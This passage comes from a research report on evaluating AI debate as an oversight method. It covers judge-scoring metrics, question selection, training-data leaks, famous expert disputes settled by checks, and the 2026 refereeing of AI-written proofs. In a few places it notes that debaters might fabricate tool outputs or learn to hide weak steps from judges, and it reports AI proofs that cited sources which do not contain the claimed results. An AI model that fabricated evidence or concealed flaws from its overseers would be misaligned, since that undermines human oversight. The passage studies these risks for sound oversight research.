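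Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each column of the table. For the expert errors, F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by twice that number plus the mistakes of both kinds: 52 / (52 + 8 + 14), or 0.70. For the experts' right answers, the same calculation gives 304 / (304 + 8 + 14), or 0.93, so macro-F1 is 0.82. A judge who always gives the same verdict gets a low macro-F1, even if most of the verdicts are right. Always agreeing with the experts would give 80% accuracy here but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 for this reason, although their test has no experts and they score whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects a model's answer. Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of questions, so scores from tests with different mixes are not comparable.

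The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the judge's disagreements line up with the experts' errors. In the example it is (26 × 152 − 8 × 14) / √(34 × 40 × 160 × 166), or 0.64. The four numbers under the root are the totals of the table's rows and columns. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, favour it because it is high only when the judge is right on most of the questions the experts got wrong and most of those they got right, and when most of its verdicts for and against the experts are correct. J doesn't measure how often the judge is correct when it contradicts the experts, which in the example is 26 times out of 34. If the experts erred on only 5% of questions, a judge with the same c and o would be wrong most of the times it contradicted them.

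| Experts wrong on | Gain over experts | Youden's J | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.5 points | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 20% | +9 points | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 50% | +30 points | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The judge has the same c and o in every row, but in the first row it does worse than the experts, and only the gain shows this. Chicco and colleagues point out that the mix in an assembled test set is often arbitrary, and that no single score gives as much information as the full table. Researchers can avoid most of the argument over metrics by reporting the four counts, from which anyone can calculate all of these scores.

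### Scores made for supervising AI

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced performance gap recovered in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained strong models on the error-prone labels of weaker ones. The measure divides the strong model's improvement over the weak model by the largest improvement available, which they estimated by training the strong model on correct labels. For debate, the baseline can be the judge's performance without help. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, for example, the model's help closed 55% of the gap between people working alone and experts on the exam questions.

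Using experts as the upper limit fails once the judge passes them. If the judge in the running example scored 60% alone and 89% after the debate, with experts at 80%, the score would be 1.45. If the judge scored 78% alone, the same final result would give 5.5, because the gap to the experts would be only 2 points. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the metric is invalid when the starting score is above the upper limit. When answers can be checked, researchers can use the experts' score as the starting point and 100% as the limit. The judge then closes 9 of the remaining 20 points, or 45%. This is the net share of expert errors that the debate removed.

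Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference measures whether a procedure rewards an AI for telling the truth. The researchers run the procedure twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and record how probable the judge considers the defended answer each time. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer in one run and 0.6 to the false answer in the other, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A protocol whose judge believes everything scores zero, because the judge considers the false answer as probable as the true one.

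This score shows better than accuracy what debate would teach a model in training. It relies on current models imitating honest and dishonest behaviour well when told to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also say that the average can hide rare but disastrous failures. The score doesn't take experts' answers into account, but researchers could calculate it separately for the questions that experts got wrong. If the judge gave the true answer a probability of 0.3 on those questions and the popular false answer 0.5, the score would be −0.51. Training on such questions would teach a model to repeat the experts' mistakes, even if the average score over all questions were positive.

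### Choosing questions before the answers are known

Researchers who look for expert errors after the fact will find the famous ones. These tend to have short, striking refutations that are easy to explain to a judge, so c will be too high. Which questions are chosen can also change results a good deal without hindsight. For example, the system built by Wen and colleagues was right on 77% of their full set of 1,585 pairs but on 64.4% of the 45 pairs they gave to experts.

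The remedy is to settle the questions, experts, debate rules and scoring method in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends this kind of pre-registration for AI evaluations. For code, the questions might be every disputed bug report in a project during a given month. For mathematics, they might be every open case on a published list that a planned computation will reach.

Some checks won't finish, and the questions they leave open are probably harder than the rest. Suppose the 200 settled questions in the example came from a list of 300, and the judge contradicted the experts on 17 of the 100 still open. The gain over the whole list could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 11.7 points, depending on who was right about those 17. Reporting only the 200 settled questions would hide this uncertainty.

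### Answers in the training data

The number of primes below one million appears in many textbooks, so a language model can recall the answer, 78,498, without any argument. The question is therefore a poor test item, though it works well as an illustration. Asking for the number of primes between two arbitrary 15-digit numbers would be safer. Recall is a bigger problem in the judge than in a debater, because a judge who remembers the answer doesn't need the debate, while a debater who remembers it still has to convince the judge.

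Khan and colleagues used the judge's score without any help to check whether it had already seen the answers. In a test against experts, this check is most informative on the questions the experts got wrong. A judge that knows less than the experts should do poorly on these by itself, so if it gets 30 of 40 such questions right before the debate, it has probably seen the answers. Wen and colleagues also made sure that every test pair included at least one idea published after their base model's training data ended, and they let the search tool retrieve only earlier papers. They then tried the system on 35 unpublished ideas, where it was right 63.6% of the time. Relying on publication dates is less safe with newer models, which may have been trained on the same papers.

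Leaks can also work against debate. A model may have read many confident statements of the experts' mistaken view and nothing about the check, which would make it worse at arguing for the true answer. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern about their own experiments. Today's models have read a great deal of expert-level human work, so it may be easier to get expert-level answers from them than it will be to get knowledge that no human has written down.

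### Debaters who can run the check

Hiding the result from the judge is not enough if a debater can produce it. A debater with a computer can count the primes itself, and the debate then tests whether it can convince a judge of something it already knows. That is worth testing, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues deliberately set this up by giving the debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have. But it shows little about whether debate can bring out an answer that neither side could look up.

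For a fair comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and external tools. Number theorists with a laptop would get the prime question right every time, so if the debaters can run programs and the experts have only pencil and paper, most of the gain may come from the computer.

Researchers can run each debate with and without the tool and record every program the debaters run. If the judge corrects 26 of 40 expert errors when the debaters have the tool and 12 when they don't, at least part of the result depends on the tool, and the experts should have it too. The judge should give no weight to a claim such as "I ran the program and it printed 78,498" unless the researchers have confirmed the output or the debater can defend the result step by step, because a dishonest debater can make up the number.

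## Expert disputes that a proof, a test or a computation settled

Proofs, tests and computations have settled real disputes among experts in probability, chess, software and pure mathematics. These checks took anywhere from a minute to more than a decade, and experts did not always accept the result when it came.

### The Monty Hall problem

In September 1990 a reader of the American magazine *Parade* asked its columnist Marilyn vos Savant about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers a switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch, because switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three.

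About 10,000 people wrote to Marilyn vos Savant about her answer to the Monty Hall problem, most of them to insist that the two closed doors were equally good. Nearly 1,000 of them had doctorates. By her count, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of the letters from universities were against her answer. The letters show that many experts were confident and wrong, but the percentages don't measure how common the mistake was among mathematicians, because people who agree with a column seldom write in.

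The answer can be checked in a minute by listing three equally likely cases. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. If the car is behind door 1, switching loses. If it is behind door 2 or door 3, the host has to open the other of those two doors, and switching wins. Vos Savant also asked school classes to play the game many times and count the results. By the end of 1992, two years after the check, she reported that 71% of the letters from academics agreed with her, up from 35%.

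Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, made the same mistake in 1995. His friend Andrew Vázsonyi recalled in *Which Door Has the Cadillac?* (1999) that he showed Erdős a decision tree, which did not convince him, and then simulated the game on a computer. Erdős reluctantly conceded the answer but complained that he still couldn't see the reason for it, and he was satisfied only after the mathematician Ronald Graham explained it. A debate judge has to decide from the arguments, without a simulation to show which answer is right.

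The answer to the Monty Hall problem also depends on the host always having to open a door with a goat, a rule that the reader's letter left out. Suppose the host instead opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to show a goat. A contestant whose first pick was right (one time in three) always sees a goat, while one whose first pick was wrong (two times in three) sees a goat only half the time. The two cases are then equally common, so switching makes no difference. Some statisticians raised this point in 1991, but vos Savant replied that nearly all her critics had understood the game as she did and still got it wrong. A simulation's result holds only for the host's rule it was programmed with, so a test question has to state that rule.

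### The hot hand and three coin flips

Many basketball players and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky called this belief in the "hot hand" a misperception of random sequences. In one of their tests, 26 college players each took about 100 shots. They compared each player's hit rate after a streak of hits with the rate after a streak of misses, and found no significant difference on average. For thirty years psychologists taught the hot hand as a standard example of a fallacy, and Daniel Kahneman repeated the claim in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

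Miller and Sanjurjo circulated their objection in 2015 and published it in 2018 as *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* They showed that this comparison is biased against finding a hot hand. One can see why with three flips of a fair coin by calculating, for each of the eight possible sequences, the proportion of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
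|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | undefined |
| TTH | 0 | – | undefined |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the eight sequences have no flip after a head, so they are excluded. The other six are equally likely, and their average proportion of heads after a head is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Most people, including most statisticians before 2015, would have said 50%.

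The coin is still fair. If the flips from all the sequences are pooled, four of the eight that follow a head are heads. The bias comes from calculating a proportion for each sequence and then averaging those proportions with equal weight. HHH, which has two heads that follow a head, counts no more than THT, which has one tail that follows a head. Gilovich and colleagues did the same thing when they averaged the players' individual percentages.

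The bias is smaller in longer sequences and larger for longer streaks. For 100 flips and streaks of three, the expected proportion of heads is about 46% after three heads and, by symmetry, about 54% after three tails. A player who shot at random would therefore appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The college players did about 3 points better after three hits, about 11 points above the difference expected by chance.

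The calculation shows that the standard measure was biased, and that finding "no difference" with it was never evidence against a hot hand. Data are needed to settle whether basketball players have one, and how large it is in a real game, where defenders may guard a successful shooter more closely and the shooter may try harder shots. Gilovich said in 2015 that the original samples were large enough for the conclusion to stand. Computation can check that reply for the 100-shot experiment, where the 8-point bias is not negligible. His reply is stronger for the season-long records of professional players that the 1985 paper also used.

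A test could therefore use the question about the measure but not the question about basketball. Experts in this case agreed for thirty years. A few lines of arithmetic would have corrected them, but nobody thought the step was worth checking.

### A sorting program

Nobody disputed the correctness of Timsort either. Tim Peters wrote this sorting method for the programming language Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. Timsort finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps a record of the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged. The programmers meant each waiting run to be longer than the next two combined. Under that rule the lengths grow quickly, so even a huge list leaves few runs waiting. The Java version therefore reserved a fixed amount of space for the record.

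In *OpenJDK's java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), de Gouw, Rot and colleagues tried to prove the Java version of TimSort correct with a program verifier and could not complete the proof. The code restored the rule that each waiting run be longer than the next two combined, but only among the most recent runs. Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks that 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and that 45 exceeds 30, and stops without checking the 120, which is now less than 80 + 45.

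The team used these violations to construct a list of about 67 million elements that overran the reserved space and crashed Java's sort. The mistaken belief had lasted 13 years, but anyone could confirm the error by running the program on that list, and the maintainers accepted the finding at once. Python's maintainers corrected the merging rule, while Java's kept the faulty rule and reserved more space. In 2018 Auger, Jugé and colleagues showed in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* that the larger space was still too small, and they crashed the repaired version too.

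### Two bishops against a knight

In one chess endgame, a player with a king and two bishops tries to beat a player with a king and a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position near the corner of the board that they believed the knight's side could defend forever. Endgame books repeated this claim for more than a century. Analysts could not find a way to break the defence, and they took this as good evidence of a draw.

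Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, settled the matter in 1983 by working backwards from won positions. Five pieces can stand on the board in at most 64⁵ ways, or about 1.07 billion. His program first marked every position in which the bishops' side had already won, by checkmate or by safely taking the knight. It then marked each position from which that side could move into a marked one, and each position from which every move by the defender led to a marked one. It repeated this until it found no new positions to mark. The Kling and Horwitz position turned out to be a win for the bishops. They can force the knight out of its corner, although the defender can sometimes set up the same defence in another corner. The longest wins take 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate.

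Chess players accepted the result, and other people's programs later reproduced it. But a player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins are draws in a real game. The world chess federation allowed extra moves for this ending and a few others for some years, then returned to 50 for all endings in 1992. As with the game-show host, a test question would have to specify which rule applies.

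The dispute lasted 132 years because neither side had short evidence for its view. To say that a player can force a win within 66 moves is to say that the player has a move for every reply, at each turn until the win. The main theorem about debate covers alternating claims of this kind.

### Two proofs that referees could not settle

Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It consisted of hundreds of pages of mathematical reasoning and extensive computer calculations, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years they said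 they were 99% sure the proof was right, but they could not certify all of it.

Hales decided to have a computer check every step. He announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, sixteen years after the original proof. Mathematicians accepted the result, and a journal published the formal proof in 2017.

The referees' answer turned out to be right, so in a test this would count as a question on which experts were correct and almost certain. But "Is Kepler's conjecture true?" would be far too easy a question, because few mathematicians doubted the conjecture. The referees were asked whether the 1998 proof was correct, and Flyspeck did not settle exactly that, because Hales had reorganised the argument before formalising it. In 2010 he and several collaborators also published a list of errors in the original. The formal proof shows that the theorem is true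 and that the original proof's general plan worked.

In a 1991 paper, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky claimed to prove that a fairly simple kind of algebraic object, in which certain laws hold exactly, can capture everything about a shape that stretching and bending don't change. Carlos Simpson disputed this in 1998 with a counterexample, showing that these objects cannot fully describe even an ordinary sphere.

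Voevodsky did not accept Simpson's counterexample until the autumn of 2013, as he recounted in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection to their theorem and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson had shown that the theorem was false but had not found the faulty step in the proof, so a reader could suppose that the mistake was in the counterexample. Other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but nobody publicly pressed Voevodsky and Kapranov, who both had strong reputations.

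Simpson was like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. His counterexample was also an ordinary prose proof, so a specialist still had to judge it. A computer-verified proof might have ended the dispute in 1998, and Voevodsky later became a leading advocate of such proofs, partly because of this experience.

### The abc conjecture

The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has lasted since 2012, and no check has settled it. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. The product is usually larger than c, but for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 3, 5 and 2, and their product is only 30. The conjecture says that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have a c greater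 than the product raised to that power.

Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted several hundred pages on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and claimed that it implies the abc conjecture. In 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, visited him and concluded that the proof had a serious gap. Kyoto University's journal accepted the papers in 2020, and one of the mathematicians who presented the decision spoke of a "totally new, innovative theory", as The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* reported. Scholze said his position was unchanged. Mochizuki was the journal's editor in chief, although the other editors said he had recused himself, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020).

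Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most specialists regard the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, but that hardly any of them will still discuss it. A label based on consensus would therefore mark the proof as failed, although much of that consensus comes from people who have stopped examining it. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that the theory needs many distinct versions of ordinary arithmetic, that a theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no effective way to exhibit them, and that Joshi's own work supplies what is missing.

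The disputed step is the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third of Mochizuki's four papers. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains the idea with a simpler operation, raising whole numbers to the power N. This preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)³ equals 2³ × 3³, but (2 + 3)³ is 125 while 2³ + 3³ is 35. The theory joins two copies of a number system through multiplication alone, and the aim is then to recover enough about addition to compare the two copies. A quantity h, called the height, measures the size of the numbers, and raising them to the power N multiplies h by N. If one can prove that h and Nh differ by at most some small error E, then h is at most E/(N − 1). A bound of this kind would imply the abc conjecture.

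The critics doubt that the argument compares the two quantities on the same scale. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the identifications they thought the proof needed and found that different routes through it gave different results. Correcting the mismatch would introduce a factor so large that the final inequality would be too weak to prove abc. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory into a different one.

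Two efforts to put the argument into Lean, a language for formal proofs, were under way in 2026. Mochizuki's own plan has five stages, and the disputed step is the first. In April he wrote that the work was in the early "skeletal" part of that stage and that the code was not yet suitable for release. He regards verification as a secondary benefit of using Lean. He thinks the logic is simple, and that Lean's main value is in showing this to mathematicians who won't study the papers without some assurance that the theory is correct.

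Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, so a skeletal formalisation can assume whatever its writers have not yet proved. Mochizuki's code covers the step from "Theorem 3.11.5" to Corollary 3.12, and he notes that no Theorem 3.11.5 appears in the original papers. Even if Lean accepts that code, critics can ask whether the new theorem follows from the original Theorem 3.11, and his group was still writing the code for that part.

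The second effort is Project LANA, which ZEN University in Japan runs with mathematicians in several countries. Its five leading members include Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and Yuichiro Hoshi. Commelin and Topaz previously led the formalisation of a difficult theorem that Scholze had asked people to check, and Hoshi also helps Mochizuki with Mochizuki's Lean code. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026), the work began in the autumn of 2023, and the team held intensive workshops for over a year to understand the theory.

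LANA published an interim report on 17 July 2026. Many members still cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). In particular, the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of one quantity should be "tautologically equivalent". The project has not decided whether this is a real gap or a limit of its members' understanding. It hopes eventually to state the remaining points precisely enough to translate them into Lean.

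Readers already disagree about what the report means. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that LANA found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had reported one, and that the journal therefore published an incomplete proof. Woit, a mathematical physicist who has followed the dispute for years, calls this his non-expert opinion. A commenter on his blog, Wolfgang Keller, quotes passages in which LANA agrees that the diagram fails but denies that the intended proof depends on it. According to those passages, the proof instead needs a different compatibility, "which is not manifestly false" but which LANA cannot prove. Both readings can be right, because LANA has trouble at the same step as Scholze and Stix but for a different reason.

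The latest public reports, from April and July 2026, describe nothing that Lean could accept or reject as a proof of the disputed step in IUT. The main obstacle is that someone first has to write down the step in a form that both sides recognise, and a program can't decide whether the writer has understood Mochizuki correctly. Length is a lesser obstacle. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude began a Lean formalisation that reached 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Press reports identify the theorem being formalised as Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians agreed on what its proof said. Even if a gap in Mochizuki's argument were confirmed, the abc conjecture could still be true.

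### Using these cases as test questions

Only the six settled disputes could have an answer key.

| Dispute | Experts before the check | Could a layperson repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Monty Hall | Most letter-writers wrong | Yes, by listing three cases |
| Hot-hand measure | Wrong | Yes for three flips, with a computer for 100 |
| Timsort | Wrong | Yes, by sorting one list |
| Two bishops against a knight | Wrong | Only with a computer |
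| Proof of Kepler's conjecture | Right and 99% sure | Only with a computer |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | Authors wrong, others unsure | No, it takes a specialist |

A judge who always contradicted the experts would get five of the six disputes right. People retell these stories because the experts were wrong, and they rarely write about the thousands of verdicts in endgame manuals that a computer has confirmed.

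The other difficulty is that some disputes are famous. Any large language model has been trained on many explanations of the Monty Hall problem. New results also spread quickly. In July 2026 an AI agent found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open question about equations built from powers of variables. Woit notes that less than 15 hours after the counterexample appeared online, someone submitted a physics paper claiming to draw consequences from it.

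Small changes to the famous questions help with both problems. If the host opens a door at random, the angry letter-writers' answer becomes correct, and a judge who has memorised "always switch" gets it wrong. For the coin flips, researchers could ask for the proportion of heads in the pooled flips, where the usual answer of one half is right. In chess, they could ask whether two knights can force checkmate against a lone king. The answer in the manuals is no, and computers have confirmed it. A judge who has learned to always pick the surprising answer will get these matched questions wrong. There are still few such questions, and similar ones have also been published.

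Chess could supply many more such cases. Programs descended from Thompson's have now solved every ending with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions, and no player or model can have memorised more than a tiny fraction of the answers. Researchers could draw 200 positions at random from the kinds that strong players find hard, record the verdicts of several grandmasters, hold debates before an amateur judge and only then look up the results in the programs' tables. Because the positions would be chosen at random, the grandmasters would err about as often in the sample as they do in such positions generally. The debaters would need to work without the tables.

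## How mathematicians judged AI-written proofs in 2026

Chess can supply any number of test positions, but researchers also want questions closer to the work people hope to give AI systems, and research mathematics produces these all the time. Mathematicians usually assess a new proof by refereeing, in which a few specialists read it and decide whether they believe it. Refereeing is expert judgment rather than a check, so a proof counted as correct because its referees accepted it has a consensus label, however careful they were.

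### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), for each question one of the mathematicians had already written a proof of about five pages or less, and no answer had appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Until then, anyone could test an AI system on questions whose answers it couldn't look up.

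The First Proof team set no grading scheme, and people graded the answers informally. Scientific American described discussion boards and social media accounts where enthusiasts analysed purported proofs from both leading mathematicians and undergraduates. A specialist has to read every answer because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems, avoids this by asking only for numbers or formulas that a program can compare with a key.

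OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five attempts that the company, after feedback from experts, thought had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for question 2, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Its staff had suggested strategies to the model and, on some questions, picked the best of several attempts, so the score doesn't show what the model could do alone. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Liu also credits OpenAI with about five correct answers, and says a majority of assessors accepted six answers from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system.

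Question 2 comes close to what a debate test needs, because informed readers believed a proof that turned out to be wrong. But those readers worked for the company that produced the proof, and nobody recorded how many outside specialists would have agreed with them.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that one other specialist had refereed. Contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit. None solved any of the final ten, so the set leans towards problems that are hard for AI systems.

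Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times while working on one problem. They were ProofCouncil (from a team mainly at ETH Zurich), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). Each of the four systems had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40, because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6.

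About 30 specialists refereed the solutions in early June, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it, and the editors then settled on one verdict. A solution passed if it was judged essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to consider whether they would trust a specialist to fix the error without reading the correction themselves. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

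| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In all, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes. (The Princeton team reported that a timing fault had corrupted some of Momus's runs.)

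A solution could pass without settling the whole question. Problem 3 can be stated as a betting game. One point is divided among several biased coins, and each coin pays its share if it lands heads, which happens with probability p. The average payout is therefore p. The question is for which values of p the chance of winning at least p is always at least p, however the point is divided. With three equal shares and p = 0.4, a player needs two heads, which happens only 35.2% of the time, so 0.4 fails. Small values of p are much harder to settle. The contributors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they suspect that it may hold up to 1/3. The one passing solution proved it for certain fractions, such as 1/4 and 2/7, and left most of the range open.

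Problem 7 is whether a space built from a certain kind of word can always be shrunk to a point. The specialists who contributed it proved a weaker property in about an hour, then spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger one. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples. In ProofCouncil's, the space is a sphere, which cannot be shrunk to a point.

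### What the referees disagreed about

The editors' summaries give the referees' individual recommendations for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 of these (12 rejections, three major revisions, six minor revisions and one essentially flawless proof) and disagreed on two. Readers could count the agreements for all 39 from the separate referee reports, which First Proof also published.

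One disagreement between the referees was over ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, though both thought the mathematics was correct. One referee asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other called the solution essentially flawless and noted only a misleading outline in the middle.

The other split was over ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8. The solution relied on a claim that it presented as known, but one of the two citations for the claim proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees agreed that the claim was not in the literature, was probably true and would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution.

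Neither split was over whether an answer passed or failed, although Scientific American reported that some answers were borderline. The referees' agreement was high, but some of it was easy to reach because several of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. The referees could also ask one another mathematical questions, though the editors told them to make their own judgments.

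Some of the reasons for the verdicts are easier to check than others. Three referees rejected the Moonshot Harness's solution to problem 3 because it relied on a false lemma, and the reports include an explicit counterexample. On problem 4, a referee disproved two of Momus's inequalities by enlarging both boxes. Doubling every edge multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem nearly identical to problem 4, and a reader can check that the paper doesn't contain it.

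Other verdicts require the reader to trust a specialist. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a negligibly small set). The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. A judge might not find it alone but could perhaps follow a critic who pointed it out, which makes it a good test of debate.

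Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that doesn't contain the result. A critic who knew this could do much better than one who checked steps at random. The pattern may not last, because debaters trained to win might learn to hide their weak steps better.

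### Errors that reviewers missed

Hard2Verify is a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Annotators with PhD-level training in mathematics labeled every step and found 42 solutions correct throughout. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked the set in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and found that five of the 42 (12%, 95% interval 5% to 25%) had a false step or lacked a necessary part of the argument. Another expert confirmed the label changes.

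In one of them, a large rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must then run from one side of the large rectangle to the other, which would leave only parallel strips. The annotators had accepted this claim, but a simple drawing refutes it. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the lower half is then cut vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, at a point that is a corner of both lower pieces but not of the upper one. No three pieces share a corner, and the pieces are not parallel strips.

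Nie and colleagues stood to benefit from these corrections because they were testing OSVerify, their own program for finding errors in proofs. Without the new labels, rejecting any of the five solutions would have lowered its score. The published counterexample settles the rectangle case regardless. For the other four, readers have short descriptions of the errors and one expert's word.

OSVerify resembles proposer-critic debate, except that the proposer doesn't reply. One model divides a solution into parts and lists possible errors. A second model decides whether each error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. Nie and colleagues tried it on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, of which people had labeled 35 valid and 59 invalid. With a fairly weak model in both roles and at most 5% of the valid solutions rejected, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid ones, compared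 with 36% for repeated votes by the same model on whole solutions. Nie and colleagues chose the cutoff for rejection on the same 94 solutions, which inflates both results. The results also measure agreement with human verdicts.

In case studies with stronger models, Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They report that it found a nontrivial mistake in every one, that human experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. They don't name the experts. Liu gives the same account but co-wrote the OSVerify paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

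Some outside evidence shows that OpenAI's preprints contained errors. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three of them less than a day later. Liu cites that release as the source of the 11 preprints, but the withdrawals don't confirm the specific mistakes OSVerify found.

In another case, Liu and two co-authors used AI to help write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by AI models found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found a mistake that affected three places, and suggested fixes. According to Nie and colleagues, human readers had also missed the mistake. Liu lists the earlier AI reviewers as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but Nie and colleagues leave out Claude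 Fable 5.1. Liu is an author of both the draft and OSVerify, and no outside referee has confirmed this account in print.

Liu also describes an AI-assisted manuscript by Q. Tang in which OSVerify caught a major error. After a repair, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify caught a second error that broke the proof. These are successes chosen by the tool's makers. They show that an error can survive many reviews, but not how often OSVerify raises false alarms on papers of this kind.

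As with Kepler's conjecture, anyone writing a debate question about one of the 11 preprints would have to specify whether it is about the theorem or the proof as written. A critic who finds a real but repairable mistake should win only if the debate is about the proof.

### Lists of unsolved questions

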